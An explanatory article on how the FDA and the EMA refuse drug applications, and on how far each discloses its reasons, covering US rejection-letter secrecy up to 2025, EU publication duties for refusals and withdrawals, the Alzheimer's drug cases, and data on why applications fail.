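# Publishing regulatory refusals, withdrawals and rejection letters for drugs

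## How drug regulators turn down a medicine

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first persuade a regulator that the medicine works, that its benefits justify its risks, and that the factory can make it to a consistent standard. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union (EU) the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the evidence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The EMA handles medicines when a company seeks one authorisation valid across the EU; national agencies authorise many others.

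An application fails when the regulator refuses the medicine or when the company, expecting problems, withdraws the application. By then the regulator's reviewers have usually written a detailed account of what was wrong, and outsiders may have no other independent assessment of the company's data. Disclosure rules, which have long differed between the United States and Europe, determine whether the public can see that account. These rules are hard to follow without knowing how each regulator reaches its decision.

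### The United States

US federal regulations set the steps for deciding on a drug application, and the government publishes the current version online in the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*. A company starts by submitting a new drug application or, for a biological product such as a vaccine or an antibody, a biologics license application. The application contains the results of laboratory, animal and human studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the proposed labelling (the instructions and warnings that would go with the product).

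The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to "file" the application. Filing means only that the agency finds the application complete enough for a full review. The FDA generally keeps to the same 60 days for biologics. If an application fails this check, the FDA declines to begin a full review and sends the company a refuse-to-file letter listing the deficiencies. An archived government page, *Refuse-to-File Letter Issued*, ties these letters to incomplete applications, and most of the grounds in the regulations involve incompleteness. For example, the company may have failed to supply required data, an accurate English translation, or the statement that its human studies followed the rules on ethics review and informed consent.

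A company that receives a refuse-to-file letter may abandon the application if it is short of money or data, or it may correct the application and resubmit it. For most grounds of refusal, it can also ask the FDA within 30 days for an informal conference. If the two sides still disagree, the company can insist that the FDA file the application "over protest", and the agency must then review it. However, the FDA may later decline approval over the same deficiency if the company has not corrected it.

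The regulations give the FDA 180 days from receiving an application to complete the full review, though the agency and the company can agree on a different period, and a major amendment can also change the deadline. During the review, staff tell the company about easily fixed problems, especially in manufacturing, so that it can address them before the deadline. About 90 days in, a company applying for a wholly new drug, or a major new use for a marketed one, can meet the reviewers to discuss how the review is going. The FDA usually holds major scientific objections until the end, because managers as well as reviewing staff must first judge the whole application.

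The FDA ends its review by sending either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which could more plainly be called a rejection letter. In a complete response letter, the agency tells the company that it will not approve the application in its present form, and why. The name dates from a 2008 rule in the Federal Register, *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug*. Before that, the FDA sent "approvable" or "not approvable" letters, whose names gave a rough idea of how far off approval was. Now a company whose main trial failed gets the same kind of letter as one whose factory failed an inspection, and an outsider who hears only that a letter has arrived cannot tell which has happened.

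In a rejection letter the FDA must describe every specific deficiency that it has identified. The regulations list twenty grounds for declining approval, and most of the important ones concern four things:

- **Efficacy.** The company lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the proposed labelling claims. That evidence has to come from adequate and well-controlled studies, in which researchers compare the drug with a placebo, another dose, another treatment or some other control, so that they can separate its effect from bias and from the natural course of the disease.
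- **Safety.** The results show that the drug is unsafe for the proposed use, or the company has not tested it well enough for anyone to know.
- **Manufacturing.** The company's methods, facilities or controls cannot reliably preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
- **Labelling.** The proposed text is false or misleading, or breaks the rules on what labels must contain.

There are uglier grounds too, such as an untrue statement of a material fact, or a company's failure to let inspectors in.

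A rejection letter may not list every deficiency. If the data clearly cannot support approval, the FDA may send the letter without doing the required inspections or reviewing the labelling. The absence of manufacturing complaints therefore does not prove that the factory passed inspection. When it can, the agency also recommends ways the company might fix the application, which could range from rewording a label to running another trial.

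The FDA rejects an application only "in its present form", so the case remains open. The agency offers the company a meeting to discuss what further steps approval would require. The company then has three options.

The company can resubmit the application after addressing all the deficiencies. The FDA then begins a new review, which takes two months for a Class 1 resubmission, covering small matters such as revised labelling, or six months for a Class 2 resubmission. The company can instead withdraw the application and still apply again later. Its third option is to ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to deny approval. Within 60 days of that request, or another period the two sides agree on, the agency must either approve the drug or formally refuse to approve it and offer the hearing.

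In the United States, the FDA formally denies an application only when the company asks for a hearing, so a drug can fail for good without a formal denial. If a company does nothing for a year after a rejection letter, the FDA may treat that as a request to withdraw the application. It must first notify the company, allow 30 days for an explanation, and grant any reasonable request for more time. FindLaw's *Complete response letter to the applicant* reproduces the matching rule for biologics, which has the same safeguards. An application can therefore sit for years after a rejection letter, and the company can call its drug delayed with some justification.

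### The European Union

In Europe, the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which consists mainly of experts from the member states, does most of the evaluation. Two of its members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, each lead a team that assesses the evidence independently of the other. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* gives a limit of 210 "active" days for the evaluation, or 150 for medicines of major public health interest that qualify for a faster track. Active days are those on which the agency's experts are working on the evaluation.

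By day 120 the committee has combined the two assessments into one report and adopted a list of questions for the company. The clock then stops while the company prepares its answers, which usually takes about three months. The experts resume when the answers arrive, and by day 180 the committee adopts an updated report. Usually it also adopts a second list, of outstanding issues, and the clock stops again for about a month. If major objections remain, either side can ask for an oral explanation, at which the company argues its case directly to the committee. The committee may also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients.

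The CHMP adopts an opinion for or against authorisation by day 210 at the latest. If its members cannot reach a consensus, the majority view becomes the opinion, and the dissenters' views go on record under their names. The whole process usually takes around a year, but it can take much longer if companies are slow to answer. The EMA found that clock stops took longer on average than the assessments in 2022, as Citeline reported in *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*.

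A negative opinion is only a recommendation. The company has 15 days after receiving it to request a re-examination, which is a second CHMP review under a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The committee considers only the points the company disputes and the scientific data it had when it gave its first opinion. It adopts a final opinion within 60 more active days. A company with new trial results therefore has to put them in a new application, whereas in the United States it can include them when it resubmits after a rejection letter.

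The Commission makes the final decision. If it refuses to authorise the medicine, the medicine is kept off the market throughout the Union.

Many companies would rather withdraw their application before the regulator decides than wait for a refusal. ("Withdrawal" can also mean pulling a marketed drug from sale.) EMA's guide to what it publishes (EMA, 2025) covers applications withdrawn before the CHMP's opinion, during a re-examination, and after the opinion but before the Commission's decision. The two lists of questions make the period before the opinion the natural time to withdraw, because a company that cannot answer the committee's objections at day 120 or day 180 has a fair idea of what the opinion will be. If it withdraws then, it never receives a refusal, so a rule that made only refusals public would leave out its application.

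The EU has adopted a new pharmaceutical law, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, that will change parts of this procedure. It enters into force on 23 December 2026. Most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), by the paediatric research network EPTRI. The standard assessment will fall from 210 days to 180, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. The text that negotiators agreed early in 2026 also bars a company from withdrawing its application on its own initiative once the CHMP has given its opinion. This would give a company that expects a negative opinion more reason to withdraw before the CHMP issues it.

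### Who wants the reasons

Patients have the most direct interest in knowing why a regulator turned down a drug. Someone with a disease that no existing drug treats may be deciding whether to wait for a new one, join a trial or try something else, and a drug that needs a second factory inspection is a much better prospect than one that did not work. Doctors face the same decisions on their patients' behalf. They also have reason to want this information when the drug is already on sale for another condition, because they can often prescribe it for the use that the regulator turned down.

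Trial participants accepted some risk, in many cases on the understanding that others would learn from the results, and some may still be taking the drug. Researchers who pool the evidence on a treatment need the failures as well as the successes. A regulator's critique can reveal weaknesses that the company's journal article leaves out, and the company may not publish an article at all.

The reasons given in a rejection letter can determine what a small company is worth to investors. New labelling might delay approval by a few months, while a new trial can take years and require more money than the company has. Rival developers want to know which trial designs, measures of benefit and manufacturing methods the regulator found inadequate, so they can avoid the same mistakes.

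The FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the page that introduces the agency's public database of the letters, emphasises these last two groups. The agency expects publication to help developers avoid "blind alleys" and to push companies to tell investors more about their dealings with it. It also mentions patients and doctors, particularly where no adequate treatment exists. The agency is defending its own policy here, and the page gives no measurements to support these expectations.

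Both systems protect confidential commercial information, mainly because releasing it could help a rival and hurt the company that paid for the research. This is business information that a regulator must not release, or may choose to withhold, because it is private to the company. Typical examples are the details of a manufacturing process and the name of a supplier that the company has never disclosed. American law also protects trade secrets, a narrower category that includes secret formulas and production methods.

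A regulator can publish a document containing such material by redacting it, which means blacking out the protected passages. Both the FDA and the EMA do this. Redaction is easy to apply to a temperature setting or a supplier's name, but harder to apply to a reviewer's conclusion that the main trial failed, which a company might well prefer to keep private even though patients and doctors most need to know it.

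Redaction leaves open whether regulators should routinely publish their reasons when they refuse a medicine or a company withdraws its application before the decision, or let the company choose whether to share them. The EMA publishes its assessment after both refusals and withdrawals, according to its *What we publish on medicines and when*. Until September 2025, the FDA kept its letters confidential for drugs it had not approved.

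## Why the FDA kept its rejection letters confidential until 2025

The FDA kept rejection letters secret mainly under two of its own regulations, one for drugs and one for biologics. Broader federal laws on business information supported those regulations, but Congress never specifically ordered the secrecy. The FDA can amend a regulation itself, after asking for public comment, but only Congress can amend a statute.

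### The FDA's own regulations

Section 314.430 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars the FDA from disclosing even that a drug application exists until it approves the drug, fully or tentatively. The FDA may confirm that the application exists earlier if this is already public knowledge, usually because the company has announced it.

*The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes research on applications for new drugs and biologics filed between 2010 and 2016. Companies disclosed almost 90% of these filings themselves, typically within a week. In most cases, then, the FDA was declining to confirm a filing that the company had already made public.

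But an announcement did not make the application's contents public. The table shows what the FDA could release at each stage. It uses the 2013 text for the rules on an application's existence and the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations for the rest.

| Status of the drug application | What the FDA could release |
|---|---|
| Not approved, and not publicly known | Nothing, not even the fact that it exists |
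| Not approved, but publicly known | The fact that it exists and, if the commissioner chooses, a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for "a specific pending issue" |
| Approved | Correspondence with the company, including earlier rejection letters, and summaries of the data, all after redaction |
| Abandoned by the company, or finally refused with all appeals over | Safety and effectiveness data, on request, unless there are extraordinary circumstances |

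The commissioner's power to release a summary exists mainly for advisory committees, the panels of outside experts that the FDA sometimes consults in public before deciding. It probably does not cover rejection letters. The law firm Ropes & Gray questioned whether a general wish for openness could count as a specific pending issue, and whether the full text of a letter could count as a summary of data.

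The provision on abandoned and refused drugs covers the company's data but not the FDA's letters. It also does not apply while a company is still working on a rejected drug, because a rejection letter is not a final refusal and the company has not abandoned the drug. The rule for biologics, section 601.51 as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), has the same secrecy before approval and the same release of correspondence afterwards, but no general right to the data on a failed product.

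The wording of these rules does not clearly cover the rejection letter itself. The drug regulation defines an application as the material that the company submits, whereas the FDA writes the letter. But the regulation also lists correspondence between the FDA and the company among the "data and information in the application" that become public on approval. If the letter is part of the application after approval, it is presumably part of it before approval too.

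The FDA itself took the restrictive view. A commenter on *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter* (2008), the rule that introduced the present rejection letters, asked the agency to promise explicitly to keep a related letter confidential. In that letter, the FDA acknowledges that a company has withdrawn its application and lists any deficiencies found so far. The agency replied that the promise was unnecessary because section 314.430 already made such communications confidential.

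The same 2008 rule made the FDA somewhat more secretive. Previously, the agency could disclose an application once it had sent an "approvable" letter, and it kept a public list of these applications. When it abolished approvable letters, it had to choose a new point for disclosure. It asked for comments on revealing an application's existence after a rejection letter unless the company objected by a set date. Six comments were in favour of waiting until approval to disclose, and one was in favour of the more open alternative. One objection was that disclosure could make a company lose its lead over competitors in reaching the market, particularly among makers of generic drugs.

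The FDA chose to wait for approval before disclosing information about an application. It cited its "long-standing presumption" that an application's existence is confidential commercial information, and worried that a system for handling objections would be burdensome and lead to accidental disclosures. It also declined to create a procedure for companies to permit disclosure, since they were free to announce their applications themselves. The agency has since proposed abandoning the presumption, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026).

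These regulations prohibited the FDA from releasing the letters, rather than just allowing it to refuse requests for them. The agency could lift the ban by rewriting the regulations, to the extent the statutes allowed.

### The federal laws behind the regulations

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must hand them over unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Businesses invoke it more than any other exemption, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *SCOTUS Expands Scope of FOIA Trade Secrets and Commercial Information Exemption*. An agency may still release a record covered by Exemption 4 if no other law forbids it.

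The Supreme Court widened this exemption in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much individual stores received through a federal food-aid programme. Under a 1974 appeals court decision, *National Parks*, the outcome would have depended on whether release threatened "substantial competitive harm" to the stores. The majority found no basis for that test in the statute, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

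Three justices dissented in part. Justice Breyer, writing for them, thought the old test too strict but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, beyond embarrassment. This matters for rejection letters because news of a failed trial may mainly embarrass the company and cost its shareholders money.

After the ruling, someone who sued the FDA for a letter could no longer win just by showing that disclosure would do the company no competitive harm. Details that the company had kept private met the first condition, and the FDA's own regulations looked very much like an assurance of privacy. The requester could still argue that the agency's criticisms were not information obtained from the company. But a reviewer can hardly explain why a trial failed without describing the trial, so the criticisms are difficult to separate from the company's information.

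Two other statutes forbid release and carry criminal penalties. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose, without legal authority, a wide range of business information that the government holds, including trade secrets, processes, operations and confidential statistical data. Ropes & Gray noted that the Act covers at least some of what the FDA calls confidential commercial information. The exception for legal authority lets the FDA authorise some disclosures by regulation, though lawyers disagree about how far this power extends.

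The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute governing the agency, has a narrower ban on revealing any method or process that qualifies as a trade secret and that officials acquired under specified parts of the Act. This clearly covers a secret manufacturing step, but it does not seem to cover a finding that patients on the drug did no better than patients on placebo.

The main obstacle to releasing redacted rejection letters was the FDA's own regulations, not the two criminal statutes. Both statutes also applied to the letters the FDA released after approval, where redaction was enough, so they don't readily explain why it withheld other letters entirely. Some details might be more sensitive while a company is still competing to reach the market, but that would justify heavier redaction rather than withholding the whole letter.

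Even supporters of disclosure have not settled whether the FDA needs a change in the law to release these letters. CSPI's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) calls for the agency to explain withdrawn applications and release the letters that rejected them. It recommends changing the regulations to allow this and warns that Congress may also have to change the law.

### Letters for successful drugs only

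Under the regulations, a rejection letter could become public if the FDA later approved the drug. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Shifting Stance on Public Disclosure*, after certain approvals, including those of wholly new drugs, the agency published a redacted package of its reviews and any earlier rejection letters. If the drug never won approval, the letter remained unpublished.

The public could therefore read about the problems that companies had fixed, but not those that had ended a drug's chances of approval. A developer could learn from a rival's manufacturing or labeling problems, yet might repeat a trial design that the FDA had already rejected in another company's application. The published letters also gave a skewed picture of why drugs fail, since they came only from applications that eventually succeeded. Patients typically could not read the letter about an experimental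 drug until the drug was available to them.

### The 2010 proposal

In May 2010 an FDA task force under Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's second-in-command, proposed ending this arrangement as part of the Obama administration's push for more open government. The FDA invited public comment in the Federal Register. Proposal 13 of the task force's 21 drafts would have required the agency to disclose refuse-to-file and rejection letters when it issued them, both for original applications and for new uses of marketed drugs. National Law Review's *Transparency Initiative* quotes this proposal and a separate one that would have required the FDA to name the company, the product and its proposed use when it received an application.

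According to Ropes & Gray, the task force expected that publishing the letters would help patients, doctors and investors. It also thought that companies sometimes gave an incomplete picture of the FDA's reasons, and that most letters would include safety or efficacy problems. It pointed out that the EMA already published its reasons for refusals, and that this policy applied to some American companies.

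The task force's proposal left out letters on generic drugs, on changes to how a company makes an approved drug, and on labelling changes. Letters about manufacturing changes contain so many trade secrets that little would be left after redaction. Labelling letters mostly record negotiations over wording, and the task force doubted that they would be worth the work of publishing. It also acknowledged that some of its ideas would need new regulations, and possibly new legislation.

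BioCentury's *Seeking Clarity on Transparency* (2010) called releasing the letters the most controversial of the proposals and predicted that investors and drug developers would disagree about it. *FDA task force calls for more disclosure of drug, device information* (O'Reilly, 2010) reported that the main trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, welcomed transparency in general but wanted the FDA to protect competition between developers. Peter Reichertz, a lawyer for smaller private firms, told O'Reilly that the letters sometimes raise "issues that aren't really issues" before the company has had time to respond, and that publishing them would make it harder for such firms to develop products.

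That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the FDA sends a rejection letter at the end of a full review, usually after months of contact with the company. A company that thinks the agency is wrong can also publish its reply. The objection does have some force for small companies, which may need to raise money while they address the issues the FDA raised.

Another objection was that rivals would exploit the letters. Karst and Torrente, two lawyers writing for an industry readership, made this argument in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015). The task force had played down the competitive value of information about applications. The lawyers replied that companies already watched public trial registries for news of one another's studies and would certainly read one another's rejection letters. They were probably right, but supporters of release saw this as one of its benefits. The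 two sides disagreed mainly about whether a company that had paid to learn something first should have to share it.

The FDA never put proposal 13 into effect. In 2011 it released parts of one rejection letter before an advisory committee meeting, but it had the company's permission. In February 2013 Commissioner Margaret Hamburg told a congressional briefing that the agency was working with industry on a way to make the letters public, as Karst and Torrente recount. That work did not lead to publication. When FDA researchers compared letters with company press releases in 2015, they still thought that publication would probably require new regulations.

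### Scott Gottlieb's retreat

Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and former FDA official who was then investing in health care companies, welcomed the 2010 proposals. He told O'Reilly that secrecy let companies misrepresent facts to investors and made investors reluctant to fund biotechnology. In 2017 President Trump nominated him to run the FDA.

In written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren during his confirmation, Gottlieb said he had long favoured releasing more information from the FDA's reviews, including redacted rejection letters, according to BioCentury's *Ahead of vote, Gottlieb advocates for public CRLs*. He said he would work with Congress, patients and industry on transparency if confirmed.

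By January 2018 Gottlieb had become more cautious. In a speech, *Fostering Transparency to Improve Public Health* (2018), he said that releasing every letter would be "administratively burdensome" because staff would have to redact them. Many letters concerned manufacturing problems that companies later fixed, and these would not help doctors treat patients. He suggested releasing only letters with particular value for public health, such as those raising safety concerns about a drug already on sale for another use. The FDA was looking for a "manageable" subset, and Gottlieb said he was inclined to think this might be possible, though he was not sure.

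Meanwhile he announced a pilot programme to publish detailed clinical trial reports, but only for up to nine approved drugs whose companies had volunteered. An academic article, *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, called it puzzling that his initiatives left out rejection letters, given the public health case for releasing them.

The FDA did not release even a subset of its rejection letters (CRLs) while Scott Gottlieb was commissioner. The headline of Endpoints News' *FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb just broke a public promise on publishing CRLs* is a little harsh, since he had promised the Senate to work on the problem but had not committed to a date or a policy. Still, he had clearly raised the expectation that the letters would be published. Fierce Biotech's *FDA chief Gottlieb backs away from plan to publish CRLs* noted that researchers and investors would still rely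 on the honesty of the companies that received the letters.

In August 2019, after leaving office, Gottlieb wrote on Twitter that the obstacle had been a lack of FDA staff to redact the letters, never industry's objections. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* treats this as a warning that still applies. His explanation is believable, because someone who knows both the drug and the law has to go through each letter line by line. But it may be incomplete, because he had also said in the 2018 speech that release might need "a change in the governing law", which more staff would not have solved.

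### What investors could learn in the meantime

Because the FDA kept rejection letters confidential, investors depended mostly on the company for news of a rejection. Publicly traded companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and must report some events sooner. *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters*, by Florence, Fox and colleagues, explains that the SEC's requirements do not specifically cover rejection letters. Companies instead have a general duty to disclose "material" developments, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to invest.

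Whether a rejection is material depends a good deal on the size of the company. Investors in a small firm that depends on one drug need to know if it is rejected, but a manufacturer with dozens or hundreds of products may not mention that it has applied. In that case the FDA could not confirm the application either, so a rejection could leave no public trace. Private companies do not have to file these reports.

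Securities law also forbids materially misleading statements. A company that has told investors about its application may have to tell them if the FDA rejects the application, because its earlier statement would otherwise leave a false impression. Companies that had announced an application generally disclosed that a rejection letter had arrived.

These duties apply to facts that matter to investors, so a company could meet them by describing the letter in its own words instead of publishing it, provided the description was not materially false or misleading. Florence and colleagues report that companies often left out details because they considered them confidential and expected to fix the problems. That judgement was sometimes fair, but the company made it when its share price might depend on what it disclosed, and outsiders could not check the judgement against the letter.

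Investors also had little warning that a rejection was coming. Companies meet FDA staff several times before they apply, and some apply against the agency's advice, knowing they may receive a rejection letter. Most companies did not reveal the details of these discussions. A separate SEC rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, bars companies from giving important information to selected analysts or investors before the public, but a company can comply by telling nobody.

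Lawsuits were a limited remedy. Shareholders often sued after a rejection lowered the share price, claiming that the company had hidden the FDA's concerns. According to Florence and colleagues, courts routinely dismissed such cases when the company had adequately warned that the agency might not approve the drug. The SEC could also investigate misleading statements, and has done so, but usually after investors had traded on them.

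Investors could sometimes learn of the FDA's doubts from an advisory committee meeting before the decision or, if the company had also applied in Europe, read about the application's problems on the EMA's website. Otherwise they had only the company's press release, if there was one, and the FDA's own researchers found in 2015 that these releases often omitted important reasons for the rejection. Garde and Hornblower (2025) reported in *FDA to Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Keep Secret* that investors had long asked the agency to publish its reasons, arguing that companies could use its silence to mislead the market.

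Confidentiality frustrated the FDA as well. A company could tell the press that the agency had been arbitrary or overcautious, and officials could not quote the rejection letter in reply. Karst and Torrente conceded that this frustration might sometimes be justified, but they did not think it was a good enough reason to end the confidentiality that companies had relied on when making their plans.

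## How Europe came to publish refusals and withdrawals

The EMA publishes its reasons because EU law requires it to. Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, adopted in 2004 and fully applied from November 2005, specifies what the agency must publish when an application is approved, refused or withdrawn. The FDA's task force proposed similar disclosures in 2010, but the FDA was free to drop the proposal.

### The duties in the 2004 Regulation

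Under Article 11, a company that withdraws its application before the CHMP has given an opinion must tell the EMA why. The EMA must then publish that explanation and any assessment report, after deleting commercially confidential information. Article 12 requires public access to information about every refusal and the reasons for it. For approvals, Article 13 requires the EMA to publish the assessment report, the reasons for the favourable opinion, and a summary that ordinary readers can understand.

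The EMA goes somewhat further than these articles require. Its policy is to publish an assessment report after a refusal, although Article 12 does not mention one. Article 11 covers only withdrawals made before the CHMP gives its opinion, but the EMA's guide also covers later withdrawals.

EMA had to work out the details itself. It wrote one paper in 2005 on publishing withdrawals and another on publishing refusals. It cites both in its response to comments on its redaction rules. Its public record of withdrawals begins on 19 January 2006, according to Hitsch and Seifert's *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (2026).

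EU lawmakers seem to have been content with the arrangement. The 2004 Regulation contained a matching duty for animal medicines, which the EMA put into practice with *Publication of Withdrawals of Marketing Authorisation Applications for Veterinary Medicinal Products* (2007). Lawmakers kept that duty when they rewrote the veterinary rules in 2019, and the new law's chapter on *Marketing authorisations* applies it to national agencies as well as the EMA. Whichever agency received the application must announce the withdrawal and publish any report or opinion it has already drawn up, except the confidential parts.

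The rules for human medicines have now changed too. The European Commission (2023) proposed replacing the 2004 Regulation as part of a wider overhaul of pharmaceutical law, and EPTRI reported that the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026. Most of the new Regulation applies only from December 2028, so the existing articles should govern publication for about two more years.

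The reform shows little sign of weakening these duties. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists the main changes, including faster assessments and fewer committees, and none concerns the publication of refusals or withdrawals. The provisions that apply immediately deal with other matters, such as drug shortages and incentives for new antimicrobials. However, a news summary could easily miss a small change of wording.

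The planned ban on withdrawing an application after the CHMP's opinion may give the public more information. Under the current rules, a company can withdraw during a re-examination, and the public then never learns what the committee would have decided the second time. If the ban also applies during re-examinations, more of them will end with a published conclusion.

### What appears and when

The public first hears of an application during the review. Every month the EMA publishes a list of the new medicines under evaluation, with each one's generic name and area of medicine. The list does not include applications for new uses of medicines already on sale, but the agency will provide that information on request.

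When an application fails, the EMA releases its documents in stages. The table gives the timetable for new medicines in EMA's guide.

| Document | After a negative opinion | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer summary | The Friday after the CHMP meeting | The Friday after the next CHMP meeting |
| Company's withdrawal letter | None | With the summary |
| Assessment report | About two weeks after the Commission's decision | Within three months of the withdrawal letter |
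| Clinical study reports | About two months after the Commission's decision | About five months after the withdrawal letter |

The question-and-answer summary explains to the general public, in plain language, what the medicine is, what the company wanted to use it for, and why the committee did not recommend it or what the committee thought when the company withdrew. The agency can publish the summary of a withdrawal sooner if the case may attract public interest. But if a company withdraws during a CHMP meeting, readers have to wait until the Friday after the following month's meeting.

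The assessment report is much more detailed. After a refusal, the EMA publishes the report that the CHMP adopted. After a withdrawal, it publishes the last report the committee had adopted, so the contents depend on how far the review had got. If the committee had not adopted one, the EMA has no assessment report to publish. The EMA also publishes the clinical study reports, which are the company's own accounts of its trials, with participants' identities removed.

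Applications for new uses follow a similar pattern. The main difference is that the refusal report appears four to five weeks after the CHMP's opinion, according to EMA's table of publication times.

### Who decides what to black out

The Regulation makes the EMA responsible for deleting confidential information, so the agency ultimately decides what to delete from an assessment report. It consults the company first, because the company knows which details it has kept private. The EMA's guide allows the agency to remove only commercially confidential information from these reports. The agency also removes addresses, telephone numbers and signatures from withdrawal letters, but leaves in the company's stated reason for withdrawing.

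A company therefore cannot veto publication or have a finding removed because it is embarrassing. But its proposals still influence the agency's decisions, because staff may struggle to judge whether a detail would help a competitor.

The clearest complaints about over-redaction concern the trial data rather than the EMA's assessments. The agency began publishing large amounts of clinical data on its own initiative in 2016. Prescrire, an independent French drug journal, welcomed this as a major advance but objected that companies could black out large portions, including parts of the clinical study reports. It also complained that the EMA had refused some of its document requests by citing unrelated lawsuits.

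The industry has pressed for broader protection. In comments on draft guidance, EFPIA (2024), the trade federation for research-based drug companies in Europe, asked regulators to consider withholding whole sections of an application. These were the entire section on manufacturing and quality, along with summaries of the manufacturing information and the animal and laboratory studies. The federation argued that these sections typically contain a high proportion of confidential information and that releasing them would not serve the public interest. The request did not cover the clinical summaries and trial reports, which matter most to doctors and patients.

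### Two Alzheimer's drugs

Lecanemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease sold as Leqembi, shows what readers can learn at each stage. The CHMP gave a negative opinion in July 2024, and the EMA published its summary the same week. According to the summary, the drug's effect in slowing cognitive decline did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects, particularly swelling and bleeding in the brain, and this risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant.

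A careful reader could already see that the company might win approval by asking to treat only people at lower risk. The company requested a re-examination, and in November 2024 the CHMP recommended the drug for people with one or no copies of the variant. A new summary explained why the committee had changed its position. The Commission authorised lecanemab for this narrower group in April 2025, after asking the committee to consider newer safety information.

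Under its timetable, the EMA publishes the full assessment report, which covers both rounds of review, about two weeks after the Commission's decision. Patients therefore had the committee's main reasons within days of the first opinion but had to wait about nine months for the detailed evidence, a long time for a family dealing with a progressive disease. Under the FDA's old practice, they would have had only the company's account until the drug was approved.

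Aducanumab, an earlier Alzheimer's antibody sold as Aduhelm, received a negative opinion from the CHMP. The company asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in April 2022, before the re-examination finished. In such cases the EMA publishes its report on the first review without details of the re-examination, according to *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026). Readers could therefore learn why the committee had turned the drug down, but not whether the company's later arguments were having any effect.

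### Why withdrawals have to be covered

Companies withdraw most failed European drug applications before a formal refusal. In *Disclosure of grounds of European withdrawn and refused applications* (2013), Tafuri, Trotta and colleagues examined 86 applications that failed between 2003 and 2010. Companies withdrew 70 of them (81%), and the other 16 were refused. A law requiring the EMA to explain only its refusals would not have covered the withdrawals.

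The proportion has changed little since. Pennings and colleagues, who work for a firm that advises drug companies on regulation, studied applications for new medicines that failed between 2021 and 2025. They excluded generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and other applications that relied on established products. Of the remaining 47, companies withdrew 31 before the CHMP gave an opinion, and the other 16 received a negative opinion.

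But some of those 16 also ended in withdrawal. Twelve companies asked for a re-examination, and five of them withdrew before it was over. In all, companies withdrew 36 of the 47 applications, and the other 11 ended in a final refusal. Publishing only final refusals would have left out 77% of the failures, close to the figure for the earlier period.

Germany limits publication in this way for some medicines its own agencies authorise. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which regulates vaccines and allergy treatments among other products, publishes its reasons for refusing an application. When a company withdraws an application, the institute publishes only the date, according to *Therapy Allergen Ordinance (TAO)*. A German company that expects a refusal can therefore keep the institute's criticisms off its website by withdrawing first.

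Publishing the company's own explanation may not be enough, because these explanations can be vague. When the maker of Rayoqta, a treatment for an eye disease that causes loss of central vision, withdrew its application, it wrote that it could not resolve the EMA's concerns in the time available, a reason recorded in NHS's *Rayoqta (abicipar pegol)*. This is probably true, but it would fit a safety problem, a weak trial or a faulty factory equally well.

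A company's stated reason for withdrawing an application can differ from the agency's view. Hitsch and Seifert examined all 330 withdrawals that the EMA published from 2006 to 2024, including generics and proposed new uses of existing drugs. In 288 cases, the CHMP did not think the company had convincingly shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. But only 247 companies gave the agency's actual or expected evaluation as their reason for withdrawing, while 49 cited marketing strategy.

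At least 41 companies withdrew an application that the committee viewed unfavourably and gave some other reason in their letter. They were not necessarily dishonest. A company may lose commercial interest in a drug because the regulator wants another expensive trial, and some letters may have described the committee's objections in other words. But the letters alone would have given readers an incomplete picture, and the EMA publishes them beside its own summaries.

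Publishing the agency's view can also help a company. In 16 of the 330 cases, the CHMP had already recommended approval when the company withdrew, mostly for strategic or economic reasons. Without the EMA's account, investors and patients might have assumed those drugs had failed.

### Why European applications fail

Because the assessment reports are public, outsiders can count the reasons applications fail. Pennings and colleagues read the reports and summaries for the 47 applications in their study and recorded which concerns contributed to each failure. For withdrawals, they mainly counted what the CHMP called "major objections", which would prevent approval if the company did not resolve them. An application could have several concerns.

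| Concern | Withdrawn before an opinion (31) | Negative opinion (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical concern | 28 (90%) | 16 (100%) |
| Trial design | 23 (74%) | 13 (81%) |
| Insufficient evidence of efficacy | 20 (65%) | 13 (81%) |
| Safety | 12 (39%) | 8 (50%) |
| Manufacturing and quality | 15 (48%) | 4 (25%) |
| Regulatory or procedural matters | 11 (35%) | 4 (25%) |
| Laboratory and animal studies | 4 (13%) | 2 (13%) |

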